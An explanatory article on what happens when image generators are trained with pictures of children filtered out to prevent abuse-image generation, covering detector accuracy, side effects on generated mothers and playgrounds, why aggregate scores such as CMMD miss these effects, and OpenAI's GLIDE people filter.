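# What happens to an AI model when a group of people, such as children, is left out of its training data

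## Why a group is removed from training data, and how removal changes a model

Training data filtering is the removal of chosen items from a dataset before a developer trains a model on it. Much of this filtering removes tiny pictures and pictures with poor captions, which make a model worse. Developers also filter by content to keep a model from learning a type of image, such as pornography, or a group of people. Children are the group most at issue because people use image generators to make sexual pictures of them, and because the large datasets used to train those generators contain photographs of children that nobody agreed to contribute.

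Leaving a group out of training data also removes other content that appears with it. A filter that discards a photograph of a child at a playground also discards an image of the playground, and quite possibly of a parent. Something similar happens by accident when a dataset never included many examples of a group, as with medical scans that come almost entirely from adults.

### How an image generator learns, and what a filter does

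A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. It learns from pictures paired with captions, which developers usually collect from web pages. The largest datasets hold billions of these pairs. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, as having three parts. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers and can expand such a grid back into a picture. A denoising network learns to connect the caption's numbers with the picture's. During training, a program adds random noise to the compressed picture, the network estimates the noise with help from the caption, and the program adjusts the network's internal settings (its weights) to make the next estimate slightly more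 accurate. After enough repetitions, the network can start from pure noise and a prompt and remove the noise step by step until a picture remains.

The model learns what pictures captioned "mother" tend to look like, including the woman's age, the room, and who else is in the frame. It isn't given a definition of the word. A new picture is roughly a sample from the range it has learned. So if the set of "mother" pictures changes, the mothers the model produces change too, even though nobody edited a picture or a caption.

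Training all three parts is expensive, so developers commonly train only the denoising network from scratch and reuse an existing text encoder and autoencoder. Filtering the picture dataset then affects only the denoising network. The text encoder can still represent the word "child", but the denoising network is trained on few or no pictures that match it.

Creţu and colleagues also define filtering formally. A concept is a yes-or-no property, such as "is a person less than 18 years old", with a labelling function that returns True for any picture showing something with that property. The filter deletes every picture-and-caption pair whose picture shows at least one unwanted concept, and the developer trains on what is left. Because the filter deletes whole pairs, the training data also loses whatever else those pictures show, such as the swings in a photograph of a child at a playground.

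Hand-labelling billions of pictures costs too much for most developers, so they use a program as the labelling function. Its detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of pictures showing the target that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of pictures without the target that it wrongly flags for removal. Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 automated child detectors. On a sample of about 10,000 captioned pictures of people, the detector with the highest detection rate caught 94% of the pictures with a child and wrongly flagged 35% of those without.

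Developers can also change a model after training. Concept erasure alters it so that it no longer produces a concept, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Filtering the training data is appealing because the model is never trained on the material.

### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means sexually explicit depictions of people under 18, including those made with AI. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) lists several harms from the AI versions, which are synthetic images of children whom nobody had previously abused, the revictimisation of known survivors, and the use of AI in grooming and sexual extortion. It rejects some people's argument that the AI versions are less harmful because no child was present. AI-generated images also make work harder for investigators, who have to work out which images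 show a real child in danger. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, cites a count by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, of 3,512 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month.

Developers can remove some CSAM from training data by comparing files with lists of known abuse images. Hardly anyone disputes that they should remove it, but doing so may not be enough, because these models can combine concepts they learned separately. A good model can produce a picture of an astronaut on a horse, for example, even if nobody has ever photographed one. Sexual imagery of children likewise combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and a dataset free of CSAM may contain many separate pictures of each. Creţu and colleagues conclude that a filter has to remove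 at least one of the two. They studied removing children because that target is narrower and less ambiguous. Some companies have removed sexual images instead. Removing every picture of a person would cover both, but the resulting model could not draw people.

Researchers don't yet fully understand when and how models combine concepts. A note in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidelines that the American child protection organisation Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human and several companies, calls this "an open area of research". It says only that a model which combines concepts well, and readily produces both sexual content and images of children, *may* also be prone to producing abuse images. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text but does not generate images, on sets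 of objects that never appeared together in its training data. It reports that CLIP's success depends on how often the objects appeared separately. If image generators behave the same way, making either sexual content or images of children scarce in the training data should make the combination harder to produce, though not impossible. In a 2024 case study from Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, Thorn calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk, partly because its training data included CSAM and partly because it mixed explicit images of adults with harmless images of minors.

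In their guidelines, Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend that developers training open source models make "best efforts" not to include images, videos or audio recordings of children in datasets that contain adult sexual content. A dataset could still include either kind of material without the other. The two organizations consider the measure relevant to open models only, and estimate its impact as significant. They also recommend that developers of de-aging tools, which make a person in a picture look younger, leave adult sexual content out of the training data altogether.

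The companies' public commitment is even looser. Thorn (2024) reported that eleven companies had agreed to the general principles by July 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The relevant principle commits them to "address the risk" of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in training data, but does not specify how.

The guidelines also warn that "overly sanitizing" a dataset could reduce a model's capabilities for outputs unrelated to child sexual abuse, but they don't estimate by how much. They suggest that developers look into dataset transparency and "bootstrapped learning", citing only a general machine learning paper. They also warn that automated filtering tools may be better at finding abuse images of light-skinned children than of dark-skinned children, so Thorn advises developers to test the tools on the full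 range of people they will be used on.

On 17 December 2025, Thorn (2025) and AISI published *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*, a safety protocol that builds on these guidelines (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse). It covers training, deployment, hosting and moderation, and applies to companies that host models as well as those that build them. AISI says that reliably detecting CSAM in training data is one of the technical problems the protocol leaves unresolved, and that checks on a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The protocol is guidance, not law. Asked in Parliament whether the British government would make it mandatory, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied in January 2026 that "no option is off the table", but did not commit to doing so (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial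 Intelligence*, 2026).

### Photographs that nobody agreed to give

In *Neglected Risks*, Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) object on privacy grounds to the presence of children's photographs in training data, regardless of what a model can be made to draw. Their main example is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned web pictures that developers have widely used to train image generators. Human Rights Watch examined less than 0.0001% of it, or fewer than 5,850 pictures, and found 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states. A second search found 190 photographs of children from every state and territory of Australia. Some captions or web addresses gave the child's name, and many of the Brazilian entries also included details of when and where the picture was taken.

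On this view, a birthday photograph is as much of a problem as any other picture of a child, since neither the child nor the parents agreed to its use. Separating images of children from pornography does not solve the lack of consent. The remedy is to find and remove every picture of an identifiable child, whatever else the dataset contains, and Caetano and colleagues built a detector to do so.

The privacy and abuse objections are reasons to remove different pictures. Using photographs that families had licensed for training would largely answer the privacy objection, but it would not address the abuse objection. Removing sexual images would largely address abuse while leaving the privacy objection unanswered. The definition of "child" also depends on the purpose. Caetano and colleagues instruct their detector to ignore drawings and children whose faces are not visible, because such pictures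 pose little risk of tracking or profiling. Creţu and colleagues, who aim to prevent abuse, count drawings, paintings and partial views of a body, since a model can learn what a child looks like from those as well. A developer who relies on a privacy filter to prevent abuse will therefore keep pictures that should be excluded for that purpose.

Caetano and colleagues think that missing a child is worse than losing a picture without one, and they chose their settings accordingly. On 1,364 hand-picked images, their preferred detector caught 99.0% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 24.4% of the rest. On 100,000 pictures from the public Open Images dataset, it caught only 71.7% of those with children. Some of the drop came from bad labels (a number of the people labelled "Girl" were grown women), but the detector also had difficulty with teenagers who look like adults. On a Brazilian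 collection of 272,245 Instagram pictures, it flagged 41,900, or 15%.

They write that removing children's images is likely to harm later applications, including ones that could handle such images safely and legally, and they ask for experiments to find out how much. The people who made the two main arguments for filtering therefore both warned of side effects, but neither group measured them.

### Four routes to side effects

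An example with invented numbers shows where the side effects come from. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pictures with "mother" in the caption. In 600 of them a child is also present, and the mothers' mean age is 30. The other 400 show a mother alone or with adults, and the mothers' mean age is 50. A developer applies a child filter with a detection rate of 94% and, for simplicity, no false positives.

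| Invented "mother" pictures | Mean age of mother | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a child | 30 | 600 | 36 |
| Without a child | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| All | | 1,000 (mean age 38) | 436 (mean age about 48) |

Pictures with a child fall from 60% of the total to about 8%, a drop the developer wanted in order to prevent abuse. The drop also affects people with legitimate uses for pictures of children, such as an illustrator of school books or a paediatric clinic preparing a leaflet, because the filter does not distinguish between purposes.

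Two concepts co-occur when they appear in the same item, so removing one also removes examples of the other. The developer was not trying to remove mothers but lost 564 of 1,000 pictures of them. The damage depends on how closely a concept is tied to the group. It might be nearly total for playgrounds and would be negligible for bridges.

Scarcity is not the only harm here, because pairings matter as well as totals. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured pairings with a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

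pmi(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that words a and b appear in the same caption, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two words were unrelated. A low value means that the pair is rarer than the frequency of each word would suggest. Qu and Xie generated pictures of about 200,000 pairs of concepts and used a CLIP model to identify the main object in each. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the rarest 5% of pairings than for the most common 5%, and the correlation between this value and accuracy was 0.97. Pasting a small picture of an object that rarely appears with the main one into an ordinary photograph also lowered accuracy, by up to 10%. Larger models did only slightly better. CLIP recognises pictures rather than generating them, so this is indirect evidence about generators, but it suggests that a model can do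 worse on a concept that is still common in a filtered dataset, in the particular settings where the filter removed many examples of it.

The change in mean age is a selection shift, a change in the make-up of the remaining data that happens because the filter removes some kinds of item more often than others. No individual mother's age changed. The average rose by ten years because the filter removed more pictures of younger mothers, who were more often shown with a child. One would expect this kind of shift in neighbouring groups, which resemble the excluded group or often appear with it, as mothers do with children. Creţu and colleagues did find that raters judged "mother" pictures to be older once the generator had trained without children. Uneven detection can shift the remaining data in the same way. If a child filter had the skin-tone bias that Thorn warns of, the children it missed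 would be disproportionately dark-skinned, and whatever protection the filter gives would be weakest for dark-skinned children.

False positives also remove data that has nothing to do with the group. Caetano and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged a picture of a crowd of adults and another of a woman holding two dolls. Filters that search captions can be set off by unrelated words. One list of words for children tested by Creţu and colleagues included "brat", and a program that searches for that string of letters will also flag "celebration". The filter that detected the most children in their tests had a false positive rate of 35%. At that rate, the invented dataset would lose another 140 pictures of mothers without children, leaving 296 pictures. The mean age would hardly change if these mistakes were random, but they probably aren't, since a child detector is more likely to flag a young-looking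 woman, or one surrounded by toys, than a woman of 70.

Developers can easily miss all this in testing because they often judge a model by an aggregate metric, a single score for its overall quality, and "mother" is only one of the many thousands of concepts that score covers.

A bigdger dataset solves part of the problem. With ten times as many pictures, the developer would keep 4,360 mothers instead of 436, which may be enough for a model to learn the concept. Their mean age would still be about 48, because the filter removes the same proportions at any scale. Creţu and colleagues therefore expect the bias in the remaining data to persist in large datasets. The usual correction is reweighting, which makes some of the remaining items count for more in training. To restore the original balance between the two kinds of picture, each of the 36 remaining pictures from the first row would have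 to count about 17 times. But those are the pictures with a child that the filter missed, so the correction would undo much of the filtering. The developer could instead give extra weight to younger women among the other 400, if there are enough of them and someone knows which they are.

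## An image generator trained without pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) trained image generators from scratch with and without pictures of children, mainly to test whether leaving out those pictures stops people from making abuse images. They also asked the models for mothers, women and playgrounds and had human raters judge the results, which directly measures how filtering out children affects concepts that often appear alongside them.

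### Two datasets, one training recipe

CC3M is a Google collection of about 3.3 million web pictures with heavily cleaned captions. The cleaning removed dates and replaced names with general words, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor". About 2.27 million of the pictures were still online in September 2024. For *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) ran an object detector over these and found people in 42%. Two of the researchers then hand-labelled a random 10,000 of the pictures that contained people. They counted a picture as showing a child if somebody in it looked more likely than not to be under 18. They failed to agree on 63 pictures, and 16.9% of the rest showed a child.

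LAION-Face, a larger and messier dataset, contains the pictures from LAION-400M in which a program found a human face. LAION-400M is a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures. Creţu and colleagues could still download 34.3 million of the roughly 50 million pictures in LAION-Face. They labelled 2,000 of these by the same rules, and 11.9% showed a child. Practically every picture in LAION-Face has a person in it, while more than half of those in CC3M have nobody, and this difference matters a great deal for pictures of playgrounds.

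All the models follow the 2022 design of Stable Diffusion 1.x and produce pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. As is usual, the team trained only the denoising network, which took about five days on four high-end processors for each dataset. Apart from the data, the team kept the filtered and unfiltered models as alike as possible, with the same initial weights, picture order and random noise. As a result, two models given the same request and starting noise often produce nearly the same picture, with the same pose, clothes and background but a person of a different age.

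### Most of the removed pictures showed no child

To choose a filter, Creţu and colleagues ran their detectors on the hand-labelled pictures. The table lists the most effective detector of each kind and the filter they used on each dataset.

| Test pictures | Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption only (DeepSeek-V3, a language model) | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Picture only (LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures) | 87.9% | 10.9% |
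| CC3M | LLaVA with caption, plus a word list (most effective, and the filter used) | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption only (DeepSeek-V3) | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Picture only (Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face and age estimator) | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Amazon Rekognition plus DeepSeek-V3 (most effective) | 92.4% | 13.3% |
| LAION-Face | LLaVA with caption, plus a word list (the filter used) | 87.3% | 18.1% |

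The best detector that Kireev and colleagues had tried on the CC3M pictures caught 75.3% of those with a child, so a detection rate of 93.9% is a large improvement. It would still leave millions of children in a dataset of billions of pictures. Searching the CC3M captions for the words "child" and "children" finds only 10.6% of the pictures that show a child, because so many captions never mention the child. The caption of one such picture is about a humpback whale washed up on a beach.

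The filter that Creţu and colleagues chose removes a picture if either of two checks flags it. The first uses LLaVA to classify whether the picture shows a child, based on the picture and its caption. The second searches the caption for any of 556 words and phrases associated with children. On the CC3M test pictures, the LLaVA check alone caught 89.8% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 13.0% of the others. Adding the word list raised those figures to 93.9% and 35.0%. The list caught about 70 more pictures with children and wrongly flagged about 1,800 more without, or roughly 26 mistakes for each additional picture caught.

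Most of those mistakes come from searching for strings of letters instead of whole words, as with "brat" in "celebration". The list also contains "son", "lass" and "chit", which appear in "person", "glass" and "architecture". The match with "person" is a particular problem because the word is a natural substitute for a name in captions cleaned the way CC3M's were. A few entries, such as "puppy" and "monkey", would flag animal pictures even if the program matched whole words. Matching whole words would have avoided most of the wrong flags while missing very few additional pictures of children. On the LAION-Face test pictures, switching from whole words to strings of letters found three more of the 237 pictures with a child and wrongly flagged about 180 more of the 1,748 without one.

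Creţu and colleagues accepted all this because they were testing filtering as a protection, and a fair test requires a filter that misses as few images of children as possible. The side effects in their main results are therefore those of an unusually aggressive filter.

The filter removed 27.2% of CC3M, although only about 7% of the dataset shows a child. Of 1,000 typical pictures in CC3M, about 419 contain people, and 16.9% of those, or 71, show a child. The filter catches 93.9% of these, or 67. It removes 272 pictures in total, so 205 of the pictures it removes, or three in four, show no child.

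The 35% false positive rate explains only some of the 205 removed pictures that show no child, because Creţu and colleagues measured it on pictures with people in them. Of the 1,000 pictures, 348 show adults and no child, and 35% of 348 is about 122. The other removed pictures, about 83, have nobody in them and make up roughly one in seven of all the pictures without people. The word list is the most likely cause of those removals, because LLaVA would seldom detect a child in an empty landscape.

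On LAION-Face, the filter removed 26.7% of the pictures, and by the same arithmetic about six in ten of the removed pictures showed no child. The team had a better detector for this dataset, but it needed 7.5 seconds per picture and would have cost about $23,400 in fees. The detector they used took nine days on eight processors. They estimate that running the most effective detectors on two billion pictures, one at a time, would take between 10 and 476 years. Developers can split some of that work among many machines, but they have to pay for the machines.

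"Trained without pictures of children" here means trained with very few, because some were still in the data. Creţu and colleagues estimate that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face, or 0.6% and 2.1% of the pictures left in each dataset.

### Mothers, women and playgrounds

The team chose three concepts that are likely to appear with children and used a single word as the prompt for each: "mother", "woman" and "playground". They generated 50 pictures per prompt with every model. For each dataset, they compared three kinds of model: one trained on unfiltered data, one trained after the main filter, and one trained after a filter with fewer false positives.

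The study used 1,135 adult raters, recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each rater saw 12 pictures from a single experiment, so nobody could compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and each picture received about five ratings. For "playground", raters gave their confidence that the picture showed one, from −3 to +3. For "mother" and "woman", they gave their confidence that the picture showed a woman aged 18 or over, estimated the age of the oldest person, and said whether it was a photograph of a person or something else, such as a painting or a doll. Asking about the oldest person was sensible because the disappearance of babies from the pictures could not by itself raise the estimated ages.

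A regression then compared each filtered model with the unfiltered model trained on the same dataset. The estimates for confidence and age also adjust for how realistic, creepy and well made a picture looked. In the table below, "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Change compared with the unfiltered model | CC3M, main filter | CC3M, fewer false positives | LAION-Face, main filter | LAION-Face, fewer false positives |
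|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mother": age in years | +12.5 | +13.6 | +8.8 | +2.9 (n.s.) |
| "Woman": age in years | −6.3 (n.s.) | −4.2 (n.s.) | +2.8 (n.s.) | −0.7 (n.s.) |
| "Mother": odds of not being a photograph of a person | ×2.4 (n.s.) | ×3.6 | ×3.7 | ×3.4 |
| "Woman": odds of not being a photograph of a person | ×0.9 (n.s.) | ×0.9 (n.s.) | ×2.2 | ×0.6 (n.s.) |
| "Mother": confidence that it shows an adult woman | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.3 (n.s.) | +0.6 |
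| "Woman": confidence that it shows an adult woman | −0.2 (n.s.) | −0.4 (n.s.) | −0.2 (n.s.) | 0.0 (n.s.) |
| "Playground": confidence that it shows a playground | −0.4 (n.s.) | −0.9 | −2.3 | −1.8 |

The age of mothers is the clearest result. With the main filter, raters judged them 12.5 years older on CC3M and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face. Based on the standard errors, the true differences could plausibly be about 7 to 18 years and 5 to 13 years, respectively. Koltermann (2026) describes the change in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an account for CISPA, the German research centre where Creţu works. The unfiltered models often drew a mother with a baby. The filtered models' pictures had no babies, as expected, and the women looked noticeably older.

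This is the selection shift that one would predict from removing mostly the younger mothers. There is good independent evidence that image generators pass on the make-up of their data in this way. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in the dataset that LAION-Face comes from. For thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they worked out how often a picture captioned with the word showed women rather than men. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures for each word. A straight line fitted to the shares of women in the data accounted for about 64% of the variation in the shares of women in the generated pictures. (The two models had learned from subsets of LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to be similar.)

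Girrbach and colleagues only observed a correlation, and they studied gender, not age. Creţu and colleagues changed the data and kept the rest of the training the same, so their result is better evidence of cause. Together, the two studies make it hard to attribute the older mothers to a quirk of the raters. But neither group measured the ages of the women in the "mother" pictures that remained after filtering, so we don't know whether the age increase in the generated mothers matched the increase in the data or exceeded it.

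The paper's introduction suggests that women in general came out older, but the regression does not support this for "woman". The estimated change is about six years younger on CC3M and under three years older on LAION-Face, and neither difference is significant. There may still be an effect, as 50 pictures leave a wide margin of error. The CC3M estimate is compatible with anything from 14 years younger to a year older, and the LAION-Face estimate only just misses significance. Still, one would expect "woman" to change less than "mother". Most pictures of women have no child in them, so a filter removes a smaller and less distinctive part of the total.

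Some of the pictures also became more like paintings. On LAION-Face, the share of "mother" pictures that were something other than a photograph of a person rose from roughly 22% to roughly 50%, a 3.7-fold increase in the odds. For "woman", the share rose from about 30% to about 48% on the same dataset but did not rise on CC3M.

Filtering out children made the generated mothers look older and more like paintings, and the reason for the second change is less obvious. Creţu and colleagues mention in passing that their filtered models also seemed to draw more mothers with head coverings. One possible explanation for all three changes is that removing family photographs leaves nuns and religious paintings as a larger share of the images captioned "mother". Researchers could check this by looking through the remaining images.

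The filter seems to have made mothers easier to generate. On CC3M, raters were one point more confident that the picture showed an adult woman. Creţu and colleagues suggest that "mother" became a simpler concept to learn once there were fewer children in the pictures. A more mundane explanation is that raters had to judge whether the woman was at least 18, and a woman who looks 12 years older passes that test more easily. The measure also doesn't capture the loss to someone who asks for a mother because they want a picture of a parent with a baby.

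The effect on playgrounds depends almost entirely on the dataset. On LAION-Face, raters' confidence that the picture showed a playground fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. This took the typical picture below the midpoint, meaning raters leaned towards saying it was not a playground. On CC3M, the main filter made no significant difference. Creţu and colleagues think this is because LAION-Face includes only pictures with a face, and a face in a playground usually belongs to a child, so removing the children removes most of the playgrounds. CC3M has plenty of pictures without people, presumably including empty playgrounds, which a properly working child detector should keep.

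They offer this as a hypothesis, and it seems a good one. If it is right, a developer who wants the model to keep generating playgrounds could add pictures of empty ones, without restoring any pictures of children. This would be harder for mothers, because the developer would need to add pictures of young women who are captioned as mothers but shown without a child.

### Requests for a child

Nobody can lawfully or ethically run this experiment on abuse material, so Creţu and colleagues used images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. Filtering gave limited protection, which was weakest for models that developers release openly.

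The same test is also relevant to legitimate uses. When asked for a child wearing glasses, the unfiltered models drew people who looked 7 or 8 years old on average. After filtering, the average apparent age was 15.0 on CC3M and 15.4 on LAION-Face. These averages cover only the pictures that a rater accepted as showing a child with glasses. The average across all the filtered models' pictures would be higher, because it would include people who looked like adults.

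Part of the shift occurs because the model draws on the adults in its training data, and part may come from uneven detection. Caetano and colleagues' detector had trouble with teenagers who look like adults. If LLaVA has the same weakness, the children remaining in the data would be disproportionately teenagers, and a model trained on them would learn to associate "child" with an age of about 15.

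When asked to draw a seven-year-old, the model produces a convincing picture of someone twice that age. A developer may well count this as a success. For an illustrator working on a reading book for seven-year-olds, it is a particularly awkward failure, because the model neither refuses the request nor produces an obvious mess.

### A filter with fewer false positives

Three in four of the pictures removed from CC3M showed no child, so some of the harm may have come from these mistakes rather than from removing children. Results from the models trained after the more careful filter partly separate the two causes, and they differ between the two datasets.

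With the more careful filter, the change in mothers' ages on LAION-Face shrank from 8.8 years to 2.9 and was no longer significant. The painterly shift for "woman" also disappeared. The main filter seems to have been removing pictures of young-looking women who had no child with them. On CC3M, though, the more careful filter left mothers 13.6 years older, slightly more than the main filter did. The more likely cause there is the removal of pictures that did show a mother and child, which even a perfectly accurate filter would remove. Playgrounds on LAION-Face also remained hard to generate, with confidence still down by 1.8 points, as would be expected if nearly all playground pictures had children in them.

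Detectors with fewer false positives usually miss more children. On the LAION-Face test pictures, for example, LLaVA without captions or the word list wrongly flagged only 3.0% of the pictures without a child, but it detected 80.2% of the children instead of 87.3%. A less strict filter may therefore keep generated mothers looking young partly because it leaves more pictures of mothers with their children in the data. If so, some of the improvement comes from leaving in pictures that the filter was meant to remove.

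With the more careful filter, two problems appeared on CC3M that the main filter had not clearly caused. Raters were significantly less confident about playgrounds, by 0.9 points, and "mother" pictures were significantly less likely to be photographs of a person. The two filters probably had much the same effect on the "mother" pictures, because the main filter had already shifted the odds in the same direction by a factor of 2.4, which only just missed significance. The playground result is harder to explain, because a filter that makes fewer mistakes should leave more playgrounds in the data. The more careful filter may have removed different pictures, not merely fewer. The result may also be chance, since a network trained twice on slightly different data will not draw every concept equally well both times.

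### Why the overall score barely moved

Before looking at single concepts, Creţu and colleagues measured their models with CMMD, an aggregate metric. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, introduced it because they considered FID, the measure that most researchers had been using, unreliable for text-to-image models. To compute CMMD, a program has the model draw a picture for each of several thousand captions. It then uses CLIP to turn every generated picture, and every real picture that belongs to those captions, into a list of numbers, and calculates the distance between the two sets from

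MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two generated pictures, y and y′ are two real ones, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k is close to 1 when two pictures have similar numbers and close to 0 when they do not. A lower distance is better, and it is zero if the generated pictures are as similar to the real ones as the real ones are to each other, because the terms then cancel.

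Creţu and colleagues calculated the score on four sets of test pictures. They trained the unfiltered models three times on CC3M and four times on LAION-Face to measure how much the score varies between training runs. In the table, the figures after ± show this variation, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

| Test pictures | CC3M, unfiltered | CC3M, filtered | LAION-Face, unfiltered | LAION-Face, filtered |
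|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, a standard test set | 1.572 ± 0.016 | 1.587 | 1.474 ± 0.027 | 1.488 |
| COCO, faces only | 1.809 ± 0.015 | 1.859 | 1.636 ± 0.033 | 1.631 |
| CC3M | 1.183 ± 0.001 | 1.221* | 1.199 ± 0.027 | 1.190 |
| CC3M, faces only | 1.395 ± 0.004 | 1.466* | 1.210 ± 0.020 | 1.206 |

Only two of the eight comparisons show a significant change, and the larger is about 5%. On LAION-Face, the filtered model scored marginally better than the average unfiltered one on three of the four test sets. But the same model could hardly draw a playground any more, and the mothers in its images looked nearly nine years older, so someone who looked only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that the filter had done no harm.

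The reason is fairly clear from the formula, which builds the score from averages over thousands of pictures. If a filter changes a small fraction of them, the score can move only roughly in proportion to that fraction. Suppose that 10 (an invented number) of the 5,000 test captions mention a playground. Even if the model gets all ten wrong, the other 99.8% of the pictures are unchanged.

The second reason is that CMMD compares one set of pictures with another and never checks whether a picture matches its own caption. This would hold even if playgrounds were common. If the model generates a pleasant lawn for "playground", the lawn looks much like other outdoor pictures in the test set, so it barely worsens the model's score. A picture of a 50-year-old mother is also realistic, even if it is a poor match for the prompt.

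Judging by the scores, the filter probably made the model trained on CC3M slightly worse overall. Both significant changes occurred when this model was tested on CC3M's own pictures, and the change was larger for pictures with faces, where children are more common. On COCO faces, its score worsened by more than three times the run-to-run variation, but this did not count as significant because three runs are too few for a sensitive test. However, a developer couldn't tell from a 5% change in the score whether to look at pictures of mothers, playgrounds, or something else.

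Other research that reports no harm from filtering has the same gap. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained a newer, transformer-based kind of image generator on about 8 million pictures, with and without the 96,000 that a safety classifier had flagged for content such as nudity, violence and weapons. They found that removing the flagged pictures did not measurably worsen three aggregate metrics, which were FID (28.1 without the flagged pictures and 27.9 with them), a score for how well pictures match their captions, and a score that predicts which pictures people will prefer. They did not test neighbouring concepts such as soldiers and hunters, which would have been obvious choices because weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged pictures.

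Their filter removed only 1.2% of the data, while the child filter removed 27% of CC3M, so I wouldn't assume that the two have similar side effects.

 Side effects from so small a removal may well have been minor. The aggregate scores cannot settle the matter either way.

### Limits of the experiment, and larger datasets

Creţu and colleagues tested three concepts that they chose as likely to be affected. Their results therefore show that filtering out images of children can change how a model depicts related concepts, but not how many of its thousands of concepts change. Schools, toys, birthday cakes and paediatric wards could all plausibly be affected.

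The table of results for the three concepts contains 28 comparisons, so one or two would probably reach the 5% level by chance. The findings about mothers' ages under the main filter and about playgrounds on LAION-Face are far too strong for this to matter, but the painterly shift for "woman" is much weaker. The regression accounts for one rater judging several pictures, but the paper doesn't describe an adjustment for several raters judging the same picture. With only 50 pictures for each concept, the lack of such an adjustment could make the results look more certain than they are.

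A more basic problem is that the team trained only one model with the main filter on each dataset. Generating more pictures from that model or recruiting more raters would measure it more precisely, but wouldn't show what a second training run would produce. The comparison also lacked a model trained after removing a random 27% of the pictures, which would have shown how much of the damage comes from having less data. Random removal seems unlikely to make the mothers in generated pictures 12 years older, but it might well make pictures of playgrounds worse.

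The models are also small and use older designs. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to affect newer designs similarly, because it changes the dataset and not the network. This expectation is reasonable for the selection shift, since any model trained on the remaining pictures will learn from the same unbalanced set. It is less certain for playgrounds, which a more capable model might learn to generate from the few examples it has.

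The most important open question is how dataset size affects these results, because companies train on billions of pictures. Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to help with scarcity but not with bias. Results from Friedrich and colleagues give some support to the expectation about bias. When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, their models produced unsafe pictures for 21.5% of test requests with a dataset of 1 million pictures and 20.6% with 8 million. Most of the requests were written to elicit such pictures. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures from the larger dataset into the smaller one, raising the proportion to 9.6%, the models produced unsafe pictures for 26.2% of requests. With the amount of training held fixed, the results depended on the proportion of unsafe pictures, not their number. If the same holds for the ages of mothers in generated pictures, making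 the dataset a thousand times larger would not change them.

That finding is harder to reconcile with another of Creţu and colleagues' expectations, that a model trained on more data will depict children more readily after filtering because more images of them slip through. Their comparison can't settle the question because, after filtering, LAION-Face contained more children than CC3M both in number and as a proportion, and the datasets differed in many other ways. To separate the effect of number from that of proportion, a researcher would have to filter datasets of several sizes down to the same proportion of children, then check how the resulting models depict children and each neighbouring concept.

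## OpenAI's filters for people and for sexual images

OpenAI encountered these side effects several years before Creţu and colleagues measured them. It trained one image generator without pictures of people in 2021, and another without sexual or violent pictures in 2022. Both datasets started with hundreds of millions of pictures, many times more than LAION-Face, so the results also provide some evidence on whether a larger dataset solves the problem.

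### GLIDE, a generator trained without people

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) describe a text-to-image model with 3.5 billion weights. They worried that people would use it for disinformation and deepfakes, so they released only a version with 300 million weights, trained on filtered data. The filters removed pictures of people and some pictures of violence and hate symbols.

To build the people filter, the team labelled several thousand pictures by hand. A program took three crops of each picture, used CLIP to turn them into lists of numbers, and averaged the lists. The team fitted a simple classifier to the averages and set its threshold to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people. An early version missed some people in poor light or partly hidden. Switching to a version of CLIP that works at a finer resolution fixed the cases the team had noticed.

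OpenAI then ran the filter on 1,024 new pictures and found no people in the ones it kept. With a sample of that size, about 3 in every 1,000 kept pictures could still show a person, which would be 300,000 in a dataset of 100 million.

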